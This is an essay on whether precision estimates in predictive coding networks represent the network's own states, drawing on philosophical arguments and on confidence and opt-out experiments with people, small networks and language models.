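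Egan raises a more general doubt in *Content is pragmatic*, where she argues that content isn't strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science and serves various heuristic purposes. Subtracting 5 from 8 gives 3 whether the numbers stand for juice, light or nothing. Her argument doesn't help Carruthers against Shea, because the content "this box is dense" would be just as dispensable as "this expectation is too low". Also, while the arithmetic determines what a network will do, it doesn't explain why the network does *better* when it gives less weight to a bad camera. To explain that, we have to mention how the camera's readings relate to the scene.

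### Fog, a hot camera and the limits of correlation

Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that correlation can't show whether a brain state represents another representation, or represents the outside world and is regularly caused by that other representation. If they are right, finding out what precision estimates correlate with won't settle what they represent. Their argument is aimed at theories that explain what a state represents by statistical dependence. In Marius Usher's version, a brain state represents whatever is most likely to produce it, provided that no other brain state is a better sign of the same thing.

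Their example is a red object moving towards someone who is looking at it. Different parts of her visual system register its colour and its motion, and a later state combines the two. The object produces the later state only through the earlier representations, so the later state should correlate at least as well with them as with the object. A moving green ball would also produce the motion representation, so the comparison is clearest if we take colour and motion together. Suppose the object produces both earlier representations 95 per cent of the time, and when both occur, they produce the later state 98 per cent of the time. The object then leads to the later state only about 93 per cent of the time. By Usher's first condition, the later state therefore fits the earlier brain states better than it fits the object, although it seems to be an ordinary perception of a moving red object.

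The same problem affects precision. A robot's camera readings might vary because of fog and because of sensor noise, which gets worse when the camera is hot. Each source normally contributes a variance of 0.5, so the total is 1 and the precision is 1. If thick fog raises its contribution to 3.5, the total rises to 4 and the precision falls to 0.25, and the same happens if heat raises the sensor's contribution to 3.5 instead.

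On a foggy coast, fog might cause 90 out of 100 drops in precision, and a theory based on correlation would favour fog as the content. If the robot moves into a warehouse, heat will cause nearly every drop. The theory would then change what precision represents, although nothing in the network has changed. The size of the recent errors will correlate with precision better than either fog or heat does, because both affect precision only through the errors. But this close correlation is poor evidence of metarepresentation, because the same reasoning would imply that an ordinary perception of a red object represents the brain.

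Sebastián and Artiga consider whether facts about function could help. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea offers a test of this kind, based on which of the correlated conditions explains why the system came to work as it does. Designers or a learning process might have kept precision weighting in the robot because it stopped the network from following bad readings. It does this equally well in fog and in heat, so neither of them explains its success. The reliability of the readings explains it, whatever makes them more or less reliable. If that reliability is the content, precision is about how well the robot's own signals match the scene.

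Precision might instead represent heat in the camera, which is a state of the robot but not a representation, just as "my eyes are tired" is about the speaker's body and not about anything she believes or sees. So showing that precision tracked the sensor and not the fog would not establish that precision was metarepresentational. The test from function supports a modest metarepresentational reading, and only for networks in which precision depends on the size of past errors.

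### What Carruthers and Williams accept

Carruthers rejects some of Shea's proposals, but he no longer denies that metarepresentation without concepts is possible. He thinks the most plausible cases are appraisals of how much a piece of mental effort is worth. In 2022, he and Williams developed this idea by distinguishing two kinds of metacognition. The model-based kind uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind. In the model-free kind, a creature represents one of its own mental states or processes without such a model. They still hold that opting out provides no evidence of model-based metacognition, and they reject some proposed examples of the model-free kind.

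Carruthers and Williams accept two sorts of example. They think that curiosity, interest and the signals that accompany a failed search of memory involve a representation with the content *unknown*. This goes further than their view in 2019, when they took a curious monkey's state to be about where the food was. The other example is mental effort. Many animals can decide whether to concentrate on something, and they think these decisions depend on a signal that represents how heavily the animal is using its executive resources, varying by degrees like a fuel gauge.

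Low precision in an observation doesn't mean that the value being estimated is unknown. In the one-variable network, the prior expectation of 0 has a precision of 1. If an observation of 4 arrives with a precision of 0.01, the estimate moves only to about 0.04, and its precision rises to the sum of the two, 1.01. Similarly, someone who has the date of a meeting in her diary can ignore an unreliable rumour about it and still know the date.

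Precision is more like the effort signal, since it varies with what is going on inside the system and regulates it. They differ in two ways. An animal appraises effort when it decides whether to continue, whereas an ordinary network just multiplies by its precision. Precision can also represent noise in the world, whereas it is harder to find something outside the animal that the effort signal could represent instead of the engagement of its executive resources. Task difficulty is one candidate, though a bored animal may put little effort into a hard task.

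By these standards, ordinary precision weighting falls outside model-free metacognition. A network that used its precision to decide whether another picture was worth getting would come closer, because it would be appraising the signal, though Carruthers and Williams could reply that the network was appraising the picture.

### Higher-order uncertainty and confidence in oneself

Some neuroscientists are more willing to describe the brain as representing its own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, define a higher-order representation as one that is about a first-order representation, for instance its strength or noise. They use an analogy with Bayes' theorem to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty representation. A likelihood-like representation estimates how unreliable a first-order signal is now, while a prior-like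 one stores how unreliable such signals usually are. The brain combines the two in a posterior-like representation, which they propose people consult when they report how sure they are.

For example, suppose a person's vision is unusually noisy on 20 per cent of trials. Her momentary estimate comes out high on 70 per cent of the noisy trials, but also on 20 per cent of the others. When it comes out high, the chance that her vision really is noisy is

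(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47.

She should still think it slightly more likely that her vision is normal. A wrong prior can therefore mislead her even if her momentary estimate is as good as possible. Winter and Peters (2022), cited by Peters and Azimi Asrari, found that mistaken expectations about noise at the edge of the visual field could explain why people's confidence there doesn't match their accuracy.

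A precision that a network learns slowly, or computes from a familiar context, resembles the prior-like kind, and the size of the latest error is a rough likelihood-like estimate. This analogy doesn't show that precision is higher-order. Peters and Azimi Asrari define their terms by what a state is about, so we would have to know what precision is about before we could apply them. They also describe two rounds of inference, in which the brain first estimates the state of the world and then estimates how uncertain that estimate is. Precision weighting belongs to the first round, since the network needs it to reach an estimate. In the one-variable network, an observation with a precision of 0.2 leads to an estimate with a precision of 1.2. The network uses the 0.2 to reach its estimate, but it doesn't need to compute the 1.2.

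Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, draws a similar distinction using reference frames. Uncertainty about the angle of a line is centred on the world, while confidence that one has judged the angle correctly is centred on oneself. Fleming reserves the word "confidence" for the second. The two often have the same value. If someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a line leans left and answers "left", she should be 80 per cent confident in her answer. But if her finger slips and she presses "right", her confidence in the response should drop to 20 per cent, while her uncertainty about the line stays the same.

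In Fleming's account, confidence also depends on a person's model of her own cognitive system, which may be inaccurate. At the optician's, for example, she attributes the blurred letters to her eyes because she knows the chart is sharp. Someone with a wrong idea of her own eyesight could see equally well but be much more or less confident, which explains why confidence may not match performance.

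Precision in an ordinary network doesn't depend on such a model. It also doesn't refer to any answer the network has given, so it would be the same before and after a slip of the finger. Fleming also treats the mechanisms that direct sensory information towards the right response as part of the first-order system, even though they control other processes. Precision weighting seems to belong in the same category. It may supply information that a judgement of confidence could use, but it isn't itself a judgement.

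The modest reading that Shea's argument supports is compatible with this. A network could represent how far off its predictions usually are without representing itself as the one making them, just as a ledger can list the errors in past forecasts without identifying the forecaster.

### Whether a precision estimate can represent itself

Even on the most generous reading, a precision estimate is about another signal. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argues that a conscious state must represent itself. In the higher-order theories he opposes, it is enough for a separate state to represent it. An estimate that prediction errors have a variance of 5 does not meet Kriegel's standard, because it represents the errors rather than itself.

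One could treat the prediction, its error and its precision as a single large state, but that state wouldn't represent itself just because one part of it is about another. Similarly, a diary in which Tuesday's entry is about Monday's doesn't thereby contain an entry about the diary as a whole. Anyone who counts the large state as self-representing has to explain why the part represents the whole and not just the other part.

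A network could also usefully estimate how reliable its precision estimates are. If it estimates a variance of 5 from four normally distributed errors, that estimate will typically be off by about 3.5, compared with about 0.1 if it uses 4,000 errors. A second estimate could track this difference and make the network slower to change a precision estimate based on plenty of evidence.

The second estimate would be about the first, so it would not be about itself either. A third estimate could cover the second, but the highest one would always lack an estimate of its own reliability. Neither an endless series nor a loop of two estimates tracking each other's reliability would help, because each estimate would still represent another estimate rather than itself.

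Sharing one precision estimate across signals comes closer to self-representation than stacking estimates does. Suppose one unit held a single precision for all the signals in the network, including its own output. If three other signals each had a mean squared error of 5 and the unit's own output had an error of 1, the average would be 4 and the correct precision 0.25. Whether the unit's estimate was correct would then depend partly on its own errors. But the unit would represent itself only as one of the signals it covered, much as a notice reading "All notices on this board are out of date" applies to itself if it is on the board. In Granier and colleagues' circuit, by contrast, each area estimates the precision of its predictions about the area below.

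## Experiments that could tell the readings apart in people and networks

Arguments about what precision represents have mostly relied on how a network is built. An experimenter can also change how precise a person expects a signal to be and see what else changes. Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, did this with clouds of moving dots.

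### Expected precision and confidence in people

On each trial, some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. Participants judged the direction and said whether they were confident or guessing. The colour of the dots predicted how strong the motion would be, but nobody told the participants this. One participant, for example, might see 52 per cent of the dots move together in blue clouds and 4 per cent in green ones. Colour always predicted motion strength in the 160 training trials. In half of the next 400 trials, 28 per cent of the dots moved together whatever the colour, so any difference between blue and green had to come from what the participant expected.

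On these medium trials, the 34 participants were confident 71 per cent of the time when they expected strong motion and 64 per cent when they expected weak motion. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, and a Bayesian comparison favoured no difference by nearly 4 to 1. Olawole-Scott and Yon repeated the experiment with 34 new people and a harder medium cloud. Confidence was 46 per cent when people expected strong motion and 42 per cent when they expected weak motion, a difference that was only just significant, and accuracy again did not differ significantly. Expectations therefore changed confidence slightly without measurably changing accuracy.

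It is tempting to conclude that confidence comes from a separate mechanism that monitors perception, but a simple first-order account predicts the same result. Suppose the signal *x* averages +*c* for rightward motion and −*c* for leftward motion, with noise of standard deviation σ. The chance of being right is then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2*c*|*x*|/σ²)).

With σ = 1 and a signal of 0.5, someone who expects *c* to be 1 should be 73 per cent confident, and someone who expects it to be 2 should be 88 per cent confident. Both give the same answer, because the answer depends only on whether *x* is positive. Since the colour doesn't predict direction, it can change confidence without changing accuracy. For this, the participant needs only an expectation about how blue dots move.

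In this formula, halving σ² has the same effect as doubling *c*. A person who expected her vision to be less noisy would therefore become more confident in the same way as one who expected stronger motion, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

Olawole-Scott and Yon were also concerned that participants might have learned only that they tended to do well with blue clouds, without learning why. That would be an expectation about their own performance. In a third experiment, 62 new participants rated how clear the medium clouds looked instead of judging their direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.600 when people expected strong motion and 0.582 when they expected weak motion. Clouds whose motion really was strong or weak were rated 0.74 and 0.42. The effect is small but reliable, and it suggests that people learned something about the signal. Olawole-Scott and Yon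 accept that participants might still have rated a cloud's clarity by asking themselves whether they could have judged its direction.

Their computational model also fits the first-order reading. It estimates the strength of each cloud as

estimate = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × evidence,

and the estimate becomes the expectation for the next cloud of that colour. If *w* is 0.5, a cloud with a strength of 0.28 seems to have a strength of 0.40 to someone who expected 0.52, and 0.16 to someone who expected 0.04. The model reproduced the difference in ratings, although this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had fitted it to the same ratings. They calculated the evidence from the movement of the dots themselves. The model thus stores an average of how strongly blue clouds move, and contains nothing about the observer's errors.

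Olawole-Scott and Yon nevertheless call precision estimates metarepresentational, because they represent uncertainty about the perceptual world. They don't call these estimates strictly metacognitive, because they reserve that word for uncertainty about decisions. But uncertainty about the world can be entirely first-order, as in the thought that the shop is probably shut. The experiments also don't show whether people would act on their altered confidence, for instance by opting out, or whether expectations alter the weights the brain gives to signals at lower levels.

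### An inner measure of confidence in predictive coding networks

Experimenters can read every inner state of a network directly. In the preprint *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (April 2026), Cacioli examined whether a predictive coding network's errors are a better guide to its accuracy than its output. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes. A function called softmax converted its output into ten probabilities that add up to 1, and the gap between the two highest was the ordinary measure of confidence.

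The K-way energy probe, where K is the number of classes, measures confidence differently. The experimenter fixes the output at one class, such as "cat", lets the layers below settle, and adds up the squared errors to get a total called the energy. She then repeats this for every other class. The probe's answer is the class with the lowest energy, and its confidence is the gap between that energy and the next lowest. Because the probe uses errors from throughout the network, one might expect it to pick up signs of trouble that the output misses.

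Cacioli argues that it mostly repeats the output. If *p* is the probability that softmax gives to class *k*, the energy for that class is approximately

E = −ln *p* + *R* + *C*.

*C* is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the gap. The term −ln *p* arises because settling barely changes the network's activity, so most of the class-dependent error appears just below the output. There the network compares the activity the picture produced with the activity that "cat" or "dog" predicts. Training makes the two match for the correct class, so a large mismatch means the class is improbable, which softmax already indicates. *R* comes from the layers further down, and nothing in training makes it depend on whether the answer is right.

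If softmax gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the first terms are 0.51 and 1.20, a gap of 0.69. If *R* is 0.4 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the gap shrinks to 0.39. If *R* is 0.9 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probe outputs "dog".

Cacioli scored each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would get higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

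| Network | Energy probe | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding, 25 passes through the data | 0.766 | 0.871 |
| Backpropagation, with top-down predictions added afterwards | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| Predictive coding trained with noisy settling | 0.753 | 0.829 |
| The same, learning from several moments of settling | 0.754 | 0.831 |

Two of Cacioli's six conditions didn't compare the probe with softmax. One confirmed that settling does almost nothing, lowering the energy only from 25.09 to 25.07. In the other, softmax confidence didn't differ consistently between networks trained by predictive coding and networks trained by backpropagation. Adding noise when testing the network only made the probe worse.

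This evidence is thin, as the preprint acknowledges. It comes from one random starting point for training, a network of about 2.1 million parameters and 1,280 test pictures, without confidence intervals. The derivation also assumes the match between the picture's activity and the correct class's prediction without proving it. In addition, the formula yields the *ratio* of the two highest probabilities, while the softmax measure in the tests was their *difference*. The two can rank pictures differently, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 have a larger difference than 0.4 and 0.15 but a smaller ratio. Part of the gap in the scores could come from comparing two different measures.

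More importantly for precision weighting, the network never learned any precision estimates. Its energy gives errors fixed weights, and Cacioli excludes networks that learn how noisy their signals are. The result is a reason not to assume that an inner quantity is about the network just because it is complicated and hard to see from outside, but it does not test whether precision estimates are about the network.

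A learned precision could make the energy more informative, but the energy would still be about the world. In Granier and colleagues' example of two classes with the same average but different spreads, the energies for a point at 2 differed by about 4.2. If the classes are equally common, this difference is the log odds, so the wide class is about 70 times as likely. The probe would then be using precision to determine which class the point came from.

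### Networks that bet on answers

Nothing inside Cacioli's network uses the probe. In 2010, Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans built simulations in which a second network used information from a first network to bet on whether the first network's answer was right. They modelled a gambling task, the learning of an artificial grammar, and blindsight, in which people respond correctly to things they deny seeing. According to *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, the second network's representations improved gradually as the first network learned its task.

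A second network's bet on a first network's answer may not involve metarepresentation, even though whether the bet wins depends on that answer. If the second network has enough information to solve the problem itself, it might bet high whenever the problem is easy, whatever the first network answered. To check, an experimenter could switch the first network's answer from "left" to "right" just before the bet, changing nothing else. If the evidence strongly favoured left, a bet about the answer should then fall, while a bet that depended only on the strength of the evidence would stay high.

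Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022), in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, gave small networks a version of Hampton's memory test. They bred the networks over many generations, selecting those that scored highest. Each network saw one of five patterns, waited, and then usually had the option to decline the test. A correct answer scored 1, an error 0 and declining 0.3, so declining was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was below 30 per cent.

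After a long delay, one evolved network got 36 per cent of the forced tests right for one of the patterns. When it could decline, it took only 27 per cent of the tests and got 84 per cent of those right. The simulation also shows how accurate it would have been on the tests it declined, about 18 per cent, which no animal experiment could measure. The network was therefore very good at picking out the tests it would fail.

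Yamato and colleagues could also see how the network did this. It stored the pattern in the strengths of its connections. If these had changed too much by the time of the choice, a particular unit became active and altered the connections leading to the decline response. In their earlier work, some networks had simply declined patterns that were hard to remember, while others had responded to a general disturbance without using the stored pattern.

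They argue that the new network meets even Carruthers's strict standard, because it first forms a second-order representation of its memory and then uses it. Yet they also describe a network that would behave the same way by using the check on its memory directly, without forming that representation. We would have to examine their wiring to tell the two networks apart. Even then, it isn't obvious why storing the result of a check should change what the result is about, since a smoke alarm's signal is no more about the alarm itself when the alarm records it.

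### Language models and tests built for animals

Researchers have most recently tried tests like those for animals on language models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, but it has no explicit precision variable, which would estimate the inverse variance of its prediction errors and multiply the errors by that estimate. Results from these models can therefore show how hard it is to interpret opting out, but not what precision represents.

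Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model is given a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has been shown. The aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. A model that used its own confidence should delegate the questions it had got wrong in an earlier test. Ackerman measured the correlation between delegating and earlier errors, controlling for topic, question length and other outward signs of difficulty. The highest correlation was only 0.3. Using the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities instead of its accuracy raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5.

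The models also relied heavily on how hard a question seemed. For example, several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored both of its members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman notes that a model choosing between writing an answer and writing the word for delegating might delegate merely because its possible answers are weak, much as in Smith's simulation of the rats. In a variation, the models could write only whether they would answer or delegate, and some still succeeded. This rules out a direct competition between the answers and the word for delegating, but the models could still be delegating whenever signal strength falls below a cutoff.

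In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to choose again without seeing what it had chosen. To succeed, it has to avoid the answer it would normally give. Several models changed their answers more often than when told only that their response had been lost, but even the best did so only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, Ackerman ruled out random guessing, deliberately implausible choices and added noise as explanations. These models might have been predicting their own answers, but they could also have followed the rule "the option that looks right is wrong", which is about the options rather than themselves.

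Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, went on to manipulate models' confidence internally. They first gave models multiple-choice questions without the option to decline, then with it. GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right without the option. With it, the model declined 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 60 per cent of the declined questions right, so it was not especially good at picking out the ones it would fail. Still, its confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than their difficulty was.

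The experimenters then altered the activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B while it read 500 other questions. They subtracted its average activity on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence questions. The model declined to answer less often when they added this difference to its activity (7.0 per cent of questions) and more often when they subtracted it (66.5 per cent). Because the questions had not changed, the experimenters had altered something inside the model that controls whether it declines.

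It is less clear that the difference Kumaran and colleagues added represented confidence in the answer. They chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the difference may have included a tendency to decline. In their analysis, 67 per cent of the effect came from a shift in probability from declining to answering. But the model picks its most probable option, so this is close to the claim that it declined less often because declining had become less probable.

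The instructions also allow a first-order reading. The model was told that some questions might have no correct answer, and to choose the extra option if it didn't see one. Choosing it could mean "none of these is right", which is a judgement about the options. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may result directly from generating an answer, as in first-order accounts.

One of their results is harder to explain by the output alone. In a separate pass, each model saw its own earlier answer and rated how likely it was to be right. This rating helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the answer's probability, although it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Of these results, it is the closest to a second network betting on a first, but the model, like that network, could have been judging the question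 afresh. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns more generally that better performance on such tasks may come from heuristics instead of access to internal states.

### Changing the precision but not the error

A predictive coding network that learns its precision would allow a cleaner intervention than the one on Gemma. In Granier and colleagues' circuit, separate connections carry the prediction and its precision, so an experimenter could weaken only the precision connections. She would also have to hold the prediction fixed, because changing the precision would otherwise alter the estimate and therefore the error. With the prediction fixed, weakening the precision connections would shrink the weighted error.

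That result would not support one reading over another, since it follows from the multiplication. A better test would compare two trials with the same weighted error but different precision, and look for any other difference between them. The example of the dense and sparse boxes can be adapted for this. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the network must answer, and it can give up points to get a second picture taken in the same conditions.

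| | Clear picture | Noisy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, *x* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Precision, π | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weighted signal, π*x* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being right now | 60% | 60% |
| Chance after a second picture | 85% | 71% |
| Value of the second picture | 0.49 | 0.21 |

If seeing a second picture lowers the network's score by 0.35, the network should request it when the first picture is clear but not when it is noisy. It can't do this from the weighted signal alone, because that is 0.2 in both cases. If precision only scales the signal, the network will treat the two trials alike. If the network chooses correctly, the experimenter could overwrite the precision value used for this choice and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Changing that value from 1 to 0.25 when the picture is clear should stop the request without affecting the answer.

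This would show that the network uses precision for something besides weighting, as an animal might use a feeling of uncertainty to decide whether to look again. It would not show that the precision is about the network itself, since the network might buy the picture because pictures are clear in these conditions. Granier and colleagues' circuit already uses precision to classify points as well, but that precision describes how widely each class is spread, which is a fact about the data.

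### Separating noise in the world from noise in the network

The robot with a hot camera needs a different test. Fog and heat can both lower the camera's precision, and Sebastián and Artiga's argument implies that correlation won't settle which of them the precision represents. Suppose the robot has two cameras, each with its own precision, and can either wait for the air to clear or switch from the left camera to the right. Fog lowers both precisions, but heat in the left camera lowers only the left one. So when the left camera's precision drops, waiting would help if the right camera's has dropped too, and switching would help if it hasn't.

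The experimenter would then introduce problems that the robot has not met, such as dust in the air and a scratched lens, and record its first choice, before it can learn from the result. If the robot has only learned what fog looks like, it should do no better than chance. If it waits for the dust to settle and switches cameras for the scratch, it is distinguishing the state of its equipment from the state of the world. Because a camera is not a representation, the experimenter would also need to add noise to the network's own layers after the picture has arrived. A network that responded by running its processing again, instead of getting a better picture, would be much harder to describe in purely first-order terms.

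Systematic mistakes would make a poorer test. They lower a learned precision just as noise does. Any predictive coding network will also correct predictions that are always too low, because errors with the same sign keep pushing them in one direction, and will leave them alone when the signal is merely noisy. This behaviour therefore would not show that a network recognises its own mistakes.

Experimenters can't add noise to a person's brain as neatly as they can to a network. Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss methods that estimate noise in brain scans, but these were designed to clean up the recordings and probably don't resemble anything the brain does to monitor itself. They also measure noise in small volumes of brain tissue, not in a particular representation. If a brain signal rose and fell with the measured noise, it might be an estimate of that noise or just an effect of it.

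It may be easier to extend the experiment with the coloured dots. One group could learn that a certain tone comes before weak motion, and another that the same tone comes before a slight blurring of the lens they are looking through. Both groups would then hear the tone before reading faint letters through a clear lens. The first group should be as confident as usual about the letters, while the second, having learned that they see badly after the tone, should be less confident even though their accuracy hasn't changed. The second group might simply expect the letters to look blurred, so the experimenter should also let them choose between adjusting the lens and brightening the letters.

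Even clear results in all these tests would not show that a precision estimate represents itself. To test this, the experimenter could disturb the estimate's own output in a network where one unit holds a single precision for that output and three other signals. If the mean squared error of the unit's output rose from 1 to 9, the average across all four signals would rise from 4 to 6, and the correct precision would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17. But it would fall by the same amount if the error of one of the other signals rose by 8, so the drop alone would not show that the unit treats its own output differently from the other signals.
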